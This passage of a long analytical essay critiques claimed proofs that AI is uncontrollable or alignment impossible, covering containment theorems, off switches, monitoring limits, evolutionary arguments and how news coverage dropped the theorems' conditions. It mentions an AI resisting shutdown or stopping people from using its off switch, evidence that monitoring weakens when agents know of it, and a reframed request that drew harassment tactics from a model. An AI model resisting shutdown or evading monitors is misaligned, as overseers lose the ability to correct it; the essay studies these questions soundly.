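The rest of Yampolskiy's case consists of limits from many fields, including control theory, computer security, economics and physics. One of them is W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Suppose a supervisor has 5 possible responses to 100 possible disturbances, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. The supervisor must then use at least one response for 20 or more disturbances, so there are at least 20 possible outcomes.

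A superintelligence could presumably think of far more plans than its supervisors have responses, but the law rules out control only if its second assumption also holds. A working off switch violates that assumption because it is a single response that leads to the same outcome, a machine that does nothing, whatever the machine was planning. People may still fail to press the switch in time, or the AI may stop them, but these serious worries don't depend on how many responses the supervisors have.

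Haider gives a compact version of the general thesis, with five constraints that "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment":

| Constraint | Main support |
|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Gödel's theorem and the order "Disobey!" |
| Indeterminacy | Facts alone don't imply values, and no fixed set of rules captures morality |
| Incorrigibility | An AI may resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals |
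| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem about systems that reason about their own proofs |
| Incomputability | The containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues |

Three of the five rest on closely related theorems about self-reference, so they aren't independent evidence. The second is a disputed position in moral philosophy. The obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't arise if a fixed checker outside the AI does the verifying.

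For incorrigibility, Haider draws on work from 2015 by Soares and colleagues, who studied an AI designed to be indifferent to whether people shut it down. Such an AI has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to make even a tiny sacrifice to keep its off switch working, so it might build helpers without one. This is a good reason to distrust that design, but it doesn't show that every other design will fail.

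Separate theorems can in principle combine into one proof, but only if together they cover every case. If one theorem rules out all AIs that can run arbitrary programs and another rules out all AIs that can't, no AI is left. The theorems on these lists don't cover every case, because developers can avoid each one in a different way and can use several of these ways in the same system. For example, they can put a time limit on an AI's calculations, use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and combine people's preferences with a Borda count. Many of these methods depend on a distinction that Yampolskiy himself makes, between an arbitrary AI and one that people design.

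The lists are better used to argue that each escape may reduce capability, and that these losses may add up until nothing useful is left. Yampolskiy suggests something like this when he says that people might find a balance by giving up some capability in return for some control. But nobody has calculated the total loss, and to do so they would have to examine actual designs.

Haider's definition of complete control makes the thesis easier to prove. It requires people both to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Proving that people can't predict everything an AI will do is therefore enough to rule out complete control, even if they can ensure that it meets the safety requirements, as they can with HaltHarm once its harmful step is removed. Haider ends by recommending risk management, with monitoring and human oversight,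 and accepts a small rate of error.

### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy also makes an argument that doesn't need an impossibility theorem. He says that nobody has proved that people can control advanced AI, and that developers should show they can before building it. Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* adds that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it.

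Computer scientists do not seem to wait for proof that a problem can be solved before they work on it. For decades, nobody knew whether any fast method could always tell if a number is prime. Researchers looked for one anyway, and three of them found it in 2002. A rule against working on alignment until somebody has proved it possible would also be self-defeating, because such a proof would have to come from work on alignment.

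The argument is much more convincing when applied to building and releasing a dangerous system. A company that wants to open a nuclear power station has to show that it is safe enough. The regulator can refuse permission without proving that safe reactors are impossible. That is reasonable because the company wants to impose a risk on other people and knows the most about its own design. The case for making AI developers produce the evidence is even stronger if the worst outcome is human extinction. This reasoning doesn't depend on Gödel's or Turing's theorems, and it would be just as reasonable if someone proved that an aligned superintelligence is possible in principle.

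*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a prize of 10 million dollars for a proof that alignment is impossible. Its analogy is that if the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated that it would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have had a clear reason to prevent the test. One commenter replied that people don't need the proof, because if a reaction will destroy everything unless it is contained, nobody should start it before the container exists, whether or not one is possible.

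Others doubted that a proof would persuade anyone, because a chief executive could answer that the proof's assumptions don't apply to their company's system. Another participant pointed out that if the world already agreed never to launch an advanced AI without a mathematical proof of alignment, people who want to restrict AI would have mostly won, and it would hardly matter whether such proofs can exist.

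Assigning the burden of proof does not settle how much proof is enough. Aviation regulators demand extensive evidence that an aircraft is safe, but not proof that it will never crash. If developers had to rule out every conceivable failure, they could never release anything, and people would lose any benefits the AI might have brought. Yampolskiy's practical proposals are less absolute than his title. He wants AI systems that people can modify, limit and understand, with a way to undo their actions, and he would consider temporary or partial bans. He also says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is hard to reconcile with AI being wholly uncontrollable.

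### Machines that maintain themselves

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry offer a different argument, based on evolution instead of logic. Ellen presents it in *The Control Problem* (2023) and credits the technical reasoning to Landry. It concerns "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning machines that keep learning and can make and maintain all their own parts without people. The argument has roughly six steps:

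1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones.
2. The new parts, and the code that runs on them, vary.
3. Variants whose effects on their surroundings help to produce more of the same become more common.
4. No control system can detect and correct all of these effects.
5. Machines need different conditions from the ones people need.
6. Over time, the machinery will therefore change the Earth until people can't live on it.

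Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence". It doesn't require the AI to want anything, just as feathers evolved without dinosaurs wanting to fly. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. According to Ellen, it makes human extinction certain in the long run.

Ellen says that a proof should define its terms, state the rules that physical systems obey, and derive a contradiction, but leaves the formal reasoning out of the post, so there is no theorem to check. The individual steps of the argument can still be assessed, and most of them are empirical claims.

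Step 3 is the most mathematical. If one variant makes up a millionth of the population and produces 1 percent more copies per generation than the rest, it will make up half after about 1,390 generations. But if a safety check removes 2 percent of that variant in every generation, it produces only 1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99 times as many copies as the rest and slowly dies out. Whether the variant spreads or dies out depends on these two rates, which the mathematics of selection doesn't determine.

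Ellen answers that a check removes only the variants it can detect, so the ones it can't detect spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. This is a real weakness of any fixed check. However, the effects that matter here would make the Earth unliveable, and people or machines could look for those directly. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every draught or simulating the weather. In the same way, a control system could measure the oxygen in the air and respond to a fall without knowing which of a billion components caused it. Ellen considers temperature and pressure misleading examples, because the machinery would also come to need countless other conditions, which its built-in detection and correction could not control. Whether a lethal change could build up unnoticed, or too fast to reverse, is an open empirical question.

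The same gap appears in step 4. Ellen lists limits on how well any system can sense, model, simulate and correct its effects, such as noise, delays and chaotic dynamics. These limits exist, and they show that control is incomplete. But Ellen writes that the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. The post doesn't estimate either amount, so it doesn't show which is greater.

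Step 5 is true, but step 6 doesn't follow directly from it. Ellen's example is that silicon melts above 1,400 °C, while a human body needs roughly room temperature. Factories already melt silicon in furnaces inside buildings where people work. Machines could need extreme conditions in some places without needing them everywhere.

The claim that extinction is certain needs a further premise, such as a fixed chance of extinction every year. However small that chance is, the total then approaches 100 percent over infinite time. But if the chance is one in a billion per year, the total is only about one in a million after a thousand years. Ellen says that the relevant period in practice is decades to centuries, and we can infer very little about the risk over such a period from convergence in the limit. If the yearly chance keeps falling because the machinery gets better at correcting its errors,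 the total may never come close to 100 percent.

A critic in the comments made several of these objections less formally. The critic argued that machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that alignment research aims to design into AI the restraint that evolution gave to children. The critic also cited the fact that most Hindus in India don't eat cows, although they could, as evidence that a more intelligent species can restrain itself for thousands of years. Ellen answered that moving into space would take a lot of resources, so some machines would stay behind, and even a few would be enough. Ellen added that cows need nearly the same environment as people, and that 4,000 years is a short time in human evolution, whereas machines could reproduce in days or months.

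These replies make the danger more plausible, but they are forecasts about how machines would evolve. The critic concluded that the argument supports "practical unsolvability" at best, not a logical impossibility. Ellen responded that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may well be right, and the question is then again who bears the burden of proof.

The argument also depends on how AI is defined. It doesn't apply to an AI that needs people to supply its electricity and chips, even if that AI is far more intelligent than they are. Ellen expects companies to automate these industries too, because machines will do the work more cheaply. If so, people could avoid the problem by keeping some essential part of production in human hands, but they would have to agree to do this and forgo the savings.

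### Could an aligned superintelligence exist?

Some people have tried to prove the opposite, that an aligned superintelligence is possible. In the discussion about the prize, one participant suggested simulating the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. If this worked, it would be a counterexample to the claim that no such design is possible.

The proposal has to work for a long time, however. At that speed, a simulated person would live through 80 years in about three days and 10,000 years in one year. All the evidence that good people stay good comes from people with ordinary lifespans and ordinary amounts of power. One objection in the post is that a person who is still trustworthy at 10,000 times normal speed might give in to new temptations at 20,000 or 30,000. The proposal also assumes that people can make accurate simulations and can tell who is moral enough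 to simulate.

*Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI* offers a more careful argument. It assumes that for every person there is a machine whose outputs are statistically indistinguishable from that person's, even for a detector that can perform up to 10³⁵ calculations. The argument replaces everyone in the world with such a copy, one at a time, starting with the most powerful. If a replacement changed what happened in the world, the rest of the world would have detected the copy, contradicting the assumption. So after the last replacement, the world should turn out exactly as it would have under human government, and the post counts an AI that achieves this as aligned. It then applies the same reasoning to the best possible government of up to 10 billion people, which would be far more capable than any real one.

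The step from one replacement to all of them has a gap, because differences too small to detect in a single copy can add up. If each replacement changes the probability of a disaster by at most one in a billion, eight billion replacements could change it from 0 to 1. The argument works only if the copies are so accurate that their combined differences are negligible, which is a much stronger assumption than that each copy is undetectable on its own. The detector must also include everything in the world that the outcome depends on, which stretches the usual idea of a Turing test even by the post's own account.

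The first definition of "aligned" is also weak. A perfect set of copies of people would be just as likely as the people themselves to start a nuclear war or build an AI that killed everyone, and would still count as aligned. The second definition avoids this by comparing the AI with the best possible team, but then somebody has to define "best" and identify that team.

A lookup table can show bare existence without copying anyone. Suppose some group of people could reach a good outcome by responding in the right way to whatever they observed. A table could list what the group should do next after every possible series of observations, and a program that followed it would reach the same outcome. If the number and length of the observations are limited, the table is finite, so the program exists in the mathematical sense. But a table for just 300 yes-or-no observations would need about 10⁹⁰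 rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build it, or know what to write in it without already knowing how to reach the good outcome. It is also debatable whether a table that only matches what people could do counts as superintelligent.

These arguments make it hard to believe that alignment is logically impossible, like a four-sided triangle. They don't help a developer decide whether to switch on a particular system, because a solution can exist without the developer knowing how to find it, and there may be only one attempt. The post about copies suggests a way to look for a solution, which is to build AI from parts that closely resemble people and organise them as people organise governments. It warns against building opaque superintelligent systems instead, and accepts that persuading everyone to avoid them is a separate problem.

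Existence arguments also leave part of Yampolskiy's thesis unrefuted, because his subject is control. A government of wise, simulated people might look after everyone well and still make all the important decisions without asking the people it governs. They would not be in control, even though the government was aligned with their welfare. Yampolskiy compares them to babies with a helpful guardian.

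## Were the premises of these theorems shown to be necessary?

Even if an aligned superintelligence could exist, the impossibility theorems still apply to every system that meets their premises. Each of the main results has at least one necessary premise, as a witness shows by escaping the conclusion without it, and present AI systems often don't meet that premise:

| Result | Premise that does the work | Witness | Does the premise hold for present AI systems? |
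|---|---|---|---|
| No checker can tell which programs are harmful | The checker must judge every program | Restricted programs, as the authors accept | No, since developers check one system |
| Rice's theorem | The property depends only on outputs | "Runs for at least seven steps", from later theory | Yes for harmful outputs, no for speed |
| No guarantee covers all finite machines | Machines can be any size | Exhaustive search up to a fixed size, in the same paper | No |
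| No AI is accurate, trusted and human-level | The AI never gives a false answer | A coin toss that people wrongly trust | No |
| Checking neural networks is NP-complete | One method must be fast on every network | Networks without negative weights | No, but a given network may still be hard |
| Tests can't certify a system | The examiner sees only outputs | Reading the circuit's wiring, in one of the papers | Yes for testers without the weights |
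| Arrow's theorem | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The Borda count, from voting theory | No, since RLHF breaks it |
| Sen's theorem | At least two people have individual rights | A rule that respects only unanimity | No, since RLHF grants nobody such rights |
| No ranking of populations meets four conditions | The quality condition | Ranking by total welfare, from moral philosophy | Only if the AI has to rank populations |
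| Behaviour doesn't reveal values | Nothing is known about how people choose | Assuming that people usually pick the better option, as the authors suggest | No, since RLHF assumes this |
| Inexact, non-trivial proxies are hackable | The agent may act at random with any probabilities | A finite set of policies, in the same paper | Roughly, since language models sample words |
| A safe objective needs too much information | One outcome's value reveals nothing about another's | Preferences that all follow from one rule | Probably not |
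| Nobody has explicit control of an AI | Every imperative sentence counts as an order | A lamp with an on–off switch | No |

The witnesses for which the table names no origin are easy to construct. For example, a coin toss has some chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, which is all that Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning requires for such questions. If only two rules were possible, and everything people wanted followed from one of them, a single bit would specify their preferences.

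Some premises are unnecessary. For example, the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not need the explicit operation HarmHumans(), because any harmful act would work in its place.

### Five steps for a new paper

A reader can examine a new impossibility proof in the same way:

1. Write out the conclusion with its quantifiers, meaning words such as "every", "some" and "no". "Democratic alignment is impossible" might become "for every voting rule, some combination of preferences makes it break a condition". That sentence leaves open how often such combinations occur.
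2. List the premises, including any that the authors don't mention. Go through the proof and ask what each step uses. An apparent counterexample is also useful, because if it meets all the listed premises, the proof either contains a mistake or relies on another premise. The verifier that could read θ revealed an unlisted premise in Agarwal's proof in this way.
3. Drop one premise at a time, keep all the others, and look for a witness. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the premise is unnecessary. Somebody has to prove the theorem without it.
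4. Ask whether the system in question meets each necessary premise.
5. Ask what the escape costs in capability, time, money or anything else people want.

A counterexample can show that a theorem needs a premise, but that premise may still be true of the system someone cares about. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about proxies can fail for an agent that never acts at random. Language models do act at random, so this exception offers little reassurance to someone training one.

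A way around a theorem may also be useless. For example, a verifier that rejects every system avoids Agarwal's trilemma by giving up completeness, but nobody could use it to choose a system.

### Von Neumann's addition rule

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof about quantum mechanics that many physicists accepted for decades. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory adds facts about each particle that determine every result, so the probabilities reflect only people's ignorance of those facts. Von Neumann concluded that such a theory could be right only if quantum mechanics was wrong.

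Von Neumann's crucial premise is that the average result for the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their separate averages, even if nobody can measure both together. Ordinary quantum states obey this rule, but he also required it of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result.

In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, Bell (1966) identified this premise as the faulty one and gave an example using spin, a property of electrons that is either +1 or −1, in suitable units, when a magnet measures it along a chosen direction. Take an electron that always gives +1 along the vertical. Let a and b be its spins along the directions 45 degrees to the left and right of vertical. According to quantum mechanics, a and b each average about 0.71. Measuring a + b takes a separate experiment with a vertical magnet, and the result is always √2, or about 1.41.

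In Bell's model, a hidden number λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −½ and ½. Both a and b are +1 if λ is above about −0.35, and both are −1 otherwise. They are therefore +1 about 85 percent of the time, which gives the correct average of 0.71. For each λ, the two results add up to 2 or −2 and never to 1.41, so the hidden states break von Neumann's rule. Yet the averages over all λ match quantum mechanics exactly.

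Bell objects to the rule because measuring a, b and a + b takes three different experiments, and there is no reason the result of one should be the sum of the results of the other two. A hidden-variable theory only has to reproduce the averages.

The philosopher Grete Hermann (1935) had made the same criticism three decades earlier. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) quotes her as writing that the proof "stands or falls" with the addition rule. If hidden variables divide a collection of particles into groups, the rule may hold for the whole collection without holding for each group. Hermann argued that assuming the rule for each group means assuming that the particles have no further features that affect the results, which is what von Neumann set out to prove.

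Scholars still disagree about how much von Neumann claimed to have proved. Dieks (2018) argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that von Neumann claimed only to exclude hidden variables that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann drew a much broader conclusion, because he wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" if another description were possible. On either reading, the proof doesn't rule out all hidden variables.

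Bell weakened the faulty premise, keeping the addition rule only for quantities that physicists can measure together. Using a theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason, he proved that this weaker premise still excludes hidden variables in most quantum systems, though not for the spin of a single electron. He then found that the new proof also had an unlisted premise, that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the physicist measures at the same time. He gave a witness for that premise too, and wrote that the danger lay "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions".

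A critic who rejects a premise of a theorem about AI should check whether a weaker premise leads to a similar difficulty. For example, if an AI's memory is limited, it is possible in principle to determine whether it will halt, but doing so can still take an impractical amount of computation.

### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

A theorem can also be correct and have reasonable premises but apply to fewer systems than its readers suppose. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied an early kind of neural network called the perceptron. It runs many small tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. They proved that if each test covers only a region of limited width, no perceptron can determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

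The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their left and right ends. The original figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the original figure's total is −1. Changing either end alone must bring the total above 0, so suppose each change adds 2. No test covers both ends, so changing both adds 4. The total is then 3, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

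Similar arithmetic prevents a single weighted sum from computing "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the proof and warns against reading it as a proof that networks with more layers are impossible. The proof needs the premise that the network has only one layer of weights, because a network with two layers can compute XOR for inputs x and y as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same.

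Minsky and Papert themselves pointed out a way around the limit on connectedness. A single test that covers the whole picture can determine the answer, but then the perceptron no longer divides the task into small local tests. Tests that cover less than the whole picture must still be large. On a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, a perceptron that recognises connectedness needs tests that each cover many hundreds of points.

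Many people nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that it had demonstrated "something much less", which concerned one-layer networks, and that more than half of the book described what perceptrons can do. By then, other researchers had trained a network with an extra layer to compute XOR. How much the book slowed research is uncertain. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the dominant account is that it curbed enthusiasm for neural networks, but Minsky and Papert wrote in 1988 that work on perceptrons had already slowed for lack of new results.

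Papert still doubted that networks with more layers would be useful. Researchers had tried them only on very small problems, and he expected them to scale badly. The theorems covered only networks with one layer, so they could not settle that question. Researchers settled it by building larger networks, and today's language models have many layers.

These two episodes don't show that the theorems about AI can be avoided in the same way. Some impossibility results can't be avoided. For example, no lossless compressor can shorten every file.

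### Kinds of impossibility and unstated assumptions

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five kinds and trace most of them to a mismatch in size, such as between a finite number of observations and an infinite number of hypotheses.

- Deduction: a finite system can't prove or compute everything that is true. They put Rice's theorem and the containment theorem here.
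- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so even unlimited data can't separate them. This is why behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's values.
- Induction: many hypotheses fit the data so far, although more data might separate them.
- Trade-offs: several desirable properties can't all be at their best together, as in Arrow's theorem and population ethics.
- Intractability: an answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory.

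The kind of impossibility suggests where to look for a way around it. For example, more data can help with a problem of induction, but a further assumption is needed when the possibilities are indistinguishable.

Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are too specific to be widely useful, or have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. For example, a proof that people can't predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence, and it doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough. They also list two claims as unproved: that an AI's decisions can't have explanations that are both fully accurate and comprehensible, and that people can't completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

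Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that the argument based on the order "Disobey!" would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. They call this counterintuitive and ask for a clearer definition of control.

The survey also covers the "no free lunch" theorems about learning, in which David Wolpert proved that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Under this premise, someone who has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has no reason to expect a 1 next. But in a world where patterns tend to continue, a method that continues them will do better than one that doesn't. The theorems show that we shouldn't expect a method to work without any assumptions, but they don't limit how well a method can work in a world with regular patterns.

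### Advice that attackers can also read

A result from October 2026 is narrow enough to take through all five steps. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can help people defend themselves without also helping those who want to hurt them. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they instead claimed to expect a coworker to treat them this way and asked what to look out for, it described the tactics, which an attacker could use as instructions.

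They model the conflict as a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. For example, suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night, and a burglar tries one of them. The guard loses 3 units if he gets through the left door, 1 if he gets through the right door, and nothing if she is watching the door he tries. Her best strategy is to watch the left door on three nights in four, chosen at random, because she then loses an average of 0.75 units a night whichever door he tries. His best strategy is to try the left door on one night in four, which wins him an average of 0.75 units a night whichever door she watches.

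In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is working out which ones to use at all. An attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can do this by seeing which attacks work best against it, and then only has to solve a set of linear equations to find his own best strategy.

Written out with its quantifiers, the theorem is that no AI meets all three of these conditions:

1. In every game, its advice enables the defender to compute her best strategy.
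2. In at least one game, its advice does not enable the attacker to compute his.
3. Its advice is public, so both sides can read and understand it.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and every problem the defender can solve, and that both sides know the payoffs. It excludes games whose payoffs coincide exactly in certain ways, but almost no games have such coincidences.

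The definition of harm also matters. It counts an attacker's learning his best strategy as harm, even if the defender loses nothing as a result. A guard who follows the published advice still loses only 0.75 units a night on average, even if the burglar has read it. What the burglar learns can benefit him only against guards who don't follow the advice.

For each of the three conditions, Mattsson and colleagues describe an AI that breaks only that one. An AI that does nothing breaks only the first, though such an AI is useless. One that publishes the defender's best strategy breaks only the second, and one that advises the defender privately breaks only the third. These examples assume that attackers can't find their best strategies without help. That assumption depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time are harder than solving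 linear equations.

Helping the defender in fewer games gains little, because the argument applies to each game separately. An AI that makes an exception for one game protects her from a better-informed attacker in that game only by giving her no advice.

Mattsson and colleagues show that partial advice can work better in another model, where the players lack information instead of computing power. The AI knows which of four equally likely situations has arisen. In A and B, the defender wins if she makes the right choice, whatever the attacker does. In C and D, the attacker wins if he makes the right choice. With no advice or full public advice, each side wins half the time. But if the AI announces only A and B, and gives the same uninformative message in C and D, the defender wins every time in A and B and half the time in C and D, or three quarters of the time overall.

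Selective silence can also backfire. In another of their examples, which isn't a zero-sum game, an AI publicly confirms when a defender is strong, so attackers infer that any defender it says nothing about is weak. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

A public chatbot nearly meets the condition about public advice. It answers each user privately, but an attacker can ask it anything a defender can. Developers don't have to release every model this way, and Mattsson and colleagues note that some already offer their most advanced models only to approved users at first. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that real victims would find easier to answer than attackers would, though attackers may learn to imitate victims.

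A developer can still set a rule for how an AI should balance helping defenders against helping attackers, and build an AI that follows it. But any such rule leaves someone worse off. Checking users' identities reduces their privacy and may shut out honest people who can't get approval. Giving everyone vaguer advice makes the AI less useful to defenders too, and competition discourages companies from doing that.

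## How did limited theorems become the claim that alignment is impossible?

People who repeat a theorem often leave out its conditions. The history of the containment paper by Alfonseca and colleagues shows how this happens, because journalists reported on both of its versions, which appeared five years apart.

### From preprint to headline

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will harm people. Somebody may still be able to settle the question for one particular program, and different methods may work for different programs.

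In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues used the phrase "arbitrary program" next to the proof but omitted it from the section heading, "Containment is incomputable", and from the abstract, where they argued that containment is impossible in principle.

The technology site Motherboard covered the preprint when it was new, and its article opened by saying that a superintelligent AI will be "impossible to contain". It then described the halting problem as the discovery that no algorithm can correctly predict whether "another algorithm" will halt, dropping the word "arbitrary". It also said that if such an AI could be contained, the halting problem would be solved. That is wrong, because solving the halting problem takes a method that works for every case, and containing one AI would settle only one.

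The same article had better passages further down, including a warning that this was all theory and the point that people might make an algorithm behave properly from the start even if no other algorithm could predict it. Alfonseca was less hopeful, and told Motherboard he believed it would not be feasible to ensure that a superintelligent AI never harms anyone. That may be true, but it is his opinion and goes well beyond the theorem.

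The journal version of "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained", published in January 2021, is more careful than the 2016 version. It adds "total" before "containment" in the abstract and the heading, though the title still lacks the word. It also adds the sentence about "no single algorithm" and a note that the halting problem doesn't prevent people from predicting whether some programs halt. But the abstract makes one claim stronger, changing the description of the simulation that strict containment requires from "infeasible" to "impossible".

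Two of the six authors worked at an institute of the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, which announced the paper in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The release again omits "total" and replaces "containment" with "control". "No single algorithm" appears only near the end, without the words that limit it. The journal paper says that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the problem, while the release says that no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world", which most readers will take to mean any AI at all.

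The release also quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the authors, who explains that a containment algorithm might stop working, and nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. But people could keep the AI switched off until the algorithm gives an answer, and treat no answer by a deadline as a refusal. The actual consequence of undecidability is that they would then reject some harmless programs.

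News sites differed in how closely they kept to the result. TNW's headline, *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021), mentioned only containment algorithms, and the article repeated "no single algorithm". ScienceAlert ran its story three times. The original headline, which Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) quotes, was "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI". In September 2022 "Calculations Show" became "Researchers Say", and by June 2023 it was "Calculations Suggest" (Nield, 2023).

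So the headline became more cautious about the calculation, which nobody doubts. The doubtful part is whether the calculation applies to an AI that people would actually build, and all three versions kept the phrase "impossible to control". The headline in the magazine IEEE Spectrum had the same misplaced caution, judging by the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That’s the Good News* (2021).

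In late 2022, Mind Matters' *Two Computer Doomsday Scenarios* said the researchers had concluded that a superintelligence would be like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, but one that "couldn't just be turned off". In the paper's proof, the off switch always works, and the only difficulty is knowing when to use it. A real superintelligence might well interfere with its off switch, but the theorem is not evidence that it would.

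Other articles went further. The subheading of Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) called controlling superintelligent creations "impossible". A Scientific American article said "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem and credited Yampolskiy's 2022 paper. In that paper's abstract, Yampolskiy claims only that people can't "fully" control advanced AI.

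### The reports of autumn 2026

Similar stories appeared on Ukrainian news sites in September and October 2026. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), or "The Limit of Superintelligence", uses the theorems of Turing and Rice to argue that nobody can build an all-powerful digital mind. It credits the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which relied on the science site Futura. Judging by the link, the title of Futura's article included the phrase "why AI will never surpass us".

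The claim about an all-powerful mind is correct, since no machine can answer every question about programs. But the theorems aren't about how machines compare with people, so an AI could surpass people at everything without being all-powerful. InternetUA also reports that nobody can create an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safety under all conditions. This is true if the checker must work on every AI, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checker for one particular AI.

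In early October a Russian-language article appeared under the headline *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). A second headline on the same page omits the word "absolutely" and reads "Scientists: Safe AI is impossible because of mathematical limits". The article credits a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gives no author, title or date for it.

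No other outlet appears to have reported such a study. Rice's paper came out in that journal in 1953, so the most likely explanation is that somebody mistook a reference to it for news. There may be a new paper that no other journalist noticed, but nothing in the article had to come from one. The article mainly draws on Rice's theorem, a quantum search method from 1996 and the travelling salesman problem, a standard textbook example.

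The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. According to the article, 20 cities can be visited in 2.4 quintillion orders, which would take a computer 77 years to go through, and 30 cities would take 8.4 quadrillion years. These figures assume that the computer tries a billion orders per second. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 avoids trying every order by recording the shortest way through each group of cities and reusing it. For n cities it takes about n²2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps per second, 30 cities take about 16 minutes, although the method needs a lot of memory. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so this method also becomes impractical with enough cities. But the time it takes to try every possibility is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

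The article makes the same mistake about safety. It claims that checking takes colossal computing power, and its example is six safety parameters with ten settings each, which make a million combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second would finish in a thousandth of a second. The article ends more sensibly by observing that developers build effective systems without absolute mathematical guarantees, though few people who saw only the headline would expect that ending.

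A third report, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("It is impossible to align AI fully with human interests", 2026), involved no theorem. It covers comments that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in an interview with the technology publication The Information about OpenAI's decision not to release a model. Russell called it unattainable to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want. He was objecting to the idea that designers can specify a powerful system's goal precisely in advance, and to treating alignment as a job that is done once. The link to The Information's article contains the word "might", which the Ukrainian headline omits, although it keeps the qualifier "fully".

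### Summaries in scholarly papers

Researchers drop conditions too. Alfonseca and colleagues left out the word "semantic" when they described Rice's theorem, and CSER left it out too in the reply that corrected them.

"AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient", a paper Großmann published in November 2026, argues that human values don't provide a single, stable target. It also argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI will meet it in open-ended use, and that even if every AI met its target, their combined effects could still be harmful.

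Software that decides where to send police can produce such an effect. Officers record more crime in the places they patrol, the software learns from those records, and it sends more officers to the same places. Each decision may look acceptable on its own. This is a good argument that alignment isn't enough, but it can't be an argument that alignment is impossible, because its premise is that developers have achieved it.

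Großmann writes that narrow alignment problems "may be solvable under restricted conditions", and that the results on the difficulty of verification don't imply that every system is hard to verify. "Not solvable" in the paper's title therefore means that no general guarantee is available, a much weaker claim than most people would take from it.

Großmann summarizes the containment theorem as showing that "deciding at runtime whether an action will cause harm is undecidable" for "sufficiently expressive systems". Alfonseca and colleagues proved a result about programs, not single actions, and they required the decision before the program runs, not at runtime. Großmann's wording also suggests that the result holds for each system in the class, but the theorem concerns a single checker that must work for all of them.

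The words "at runtime" matter most, because Großmann uses the theorem to argue that monitoring an AI can't reliably detect harm. But a monitor can block HaltHarm's harmful step without predicting whether the program will reach it. The summary is defensible for one kind of action, starting an arbitrary program on a computer the monitor can't reach.

Großmann has better evidence against relying on monitors than the containment theorem, and the case would be just as strong without the theorem. One study found that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know about it. Another proved that some language models can have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

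### Four small changes

A series of changes that each look harmless can turn a theorem into a slogan. For example, the theorem might start as "No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will harm people."

| Change | What the claim becomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
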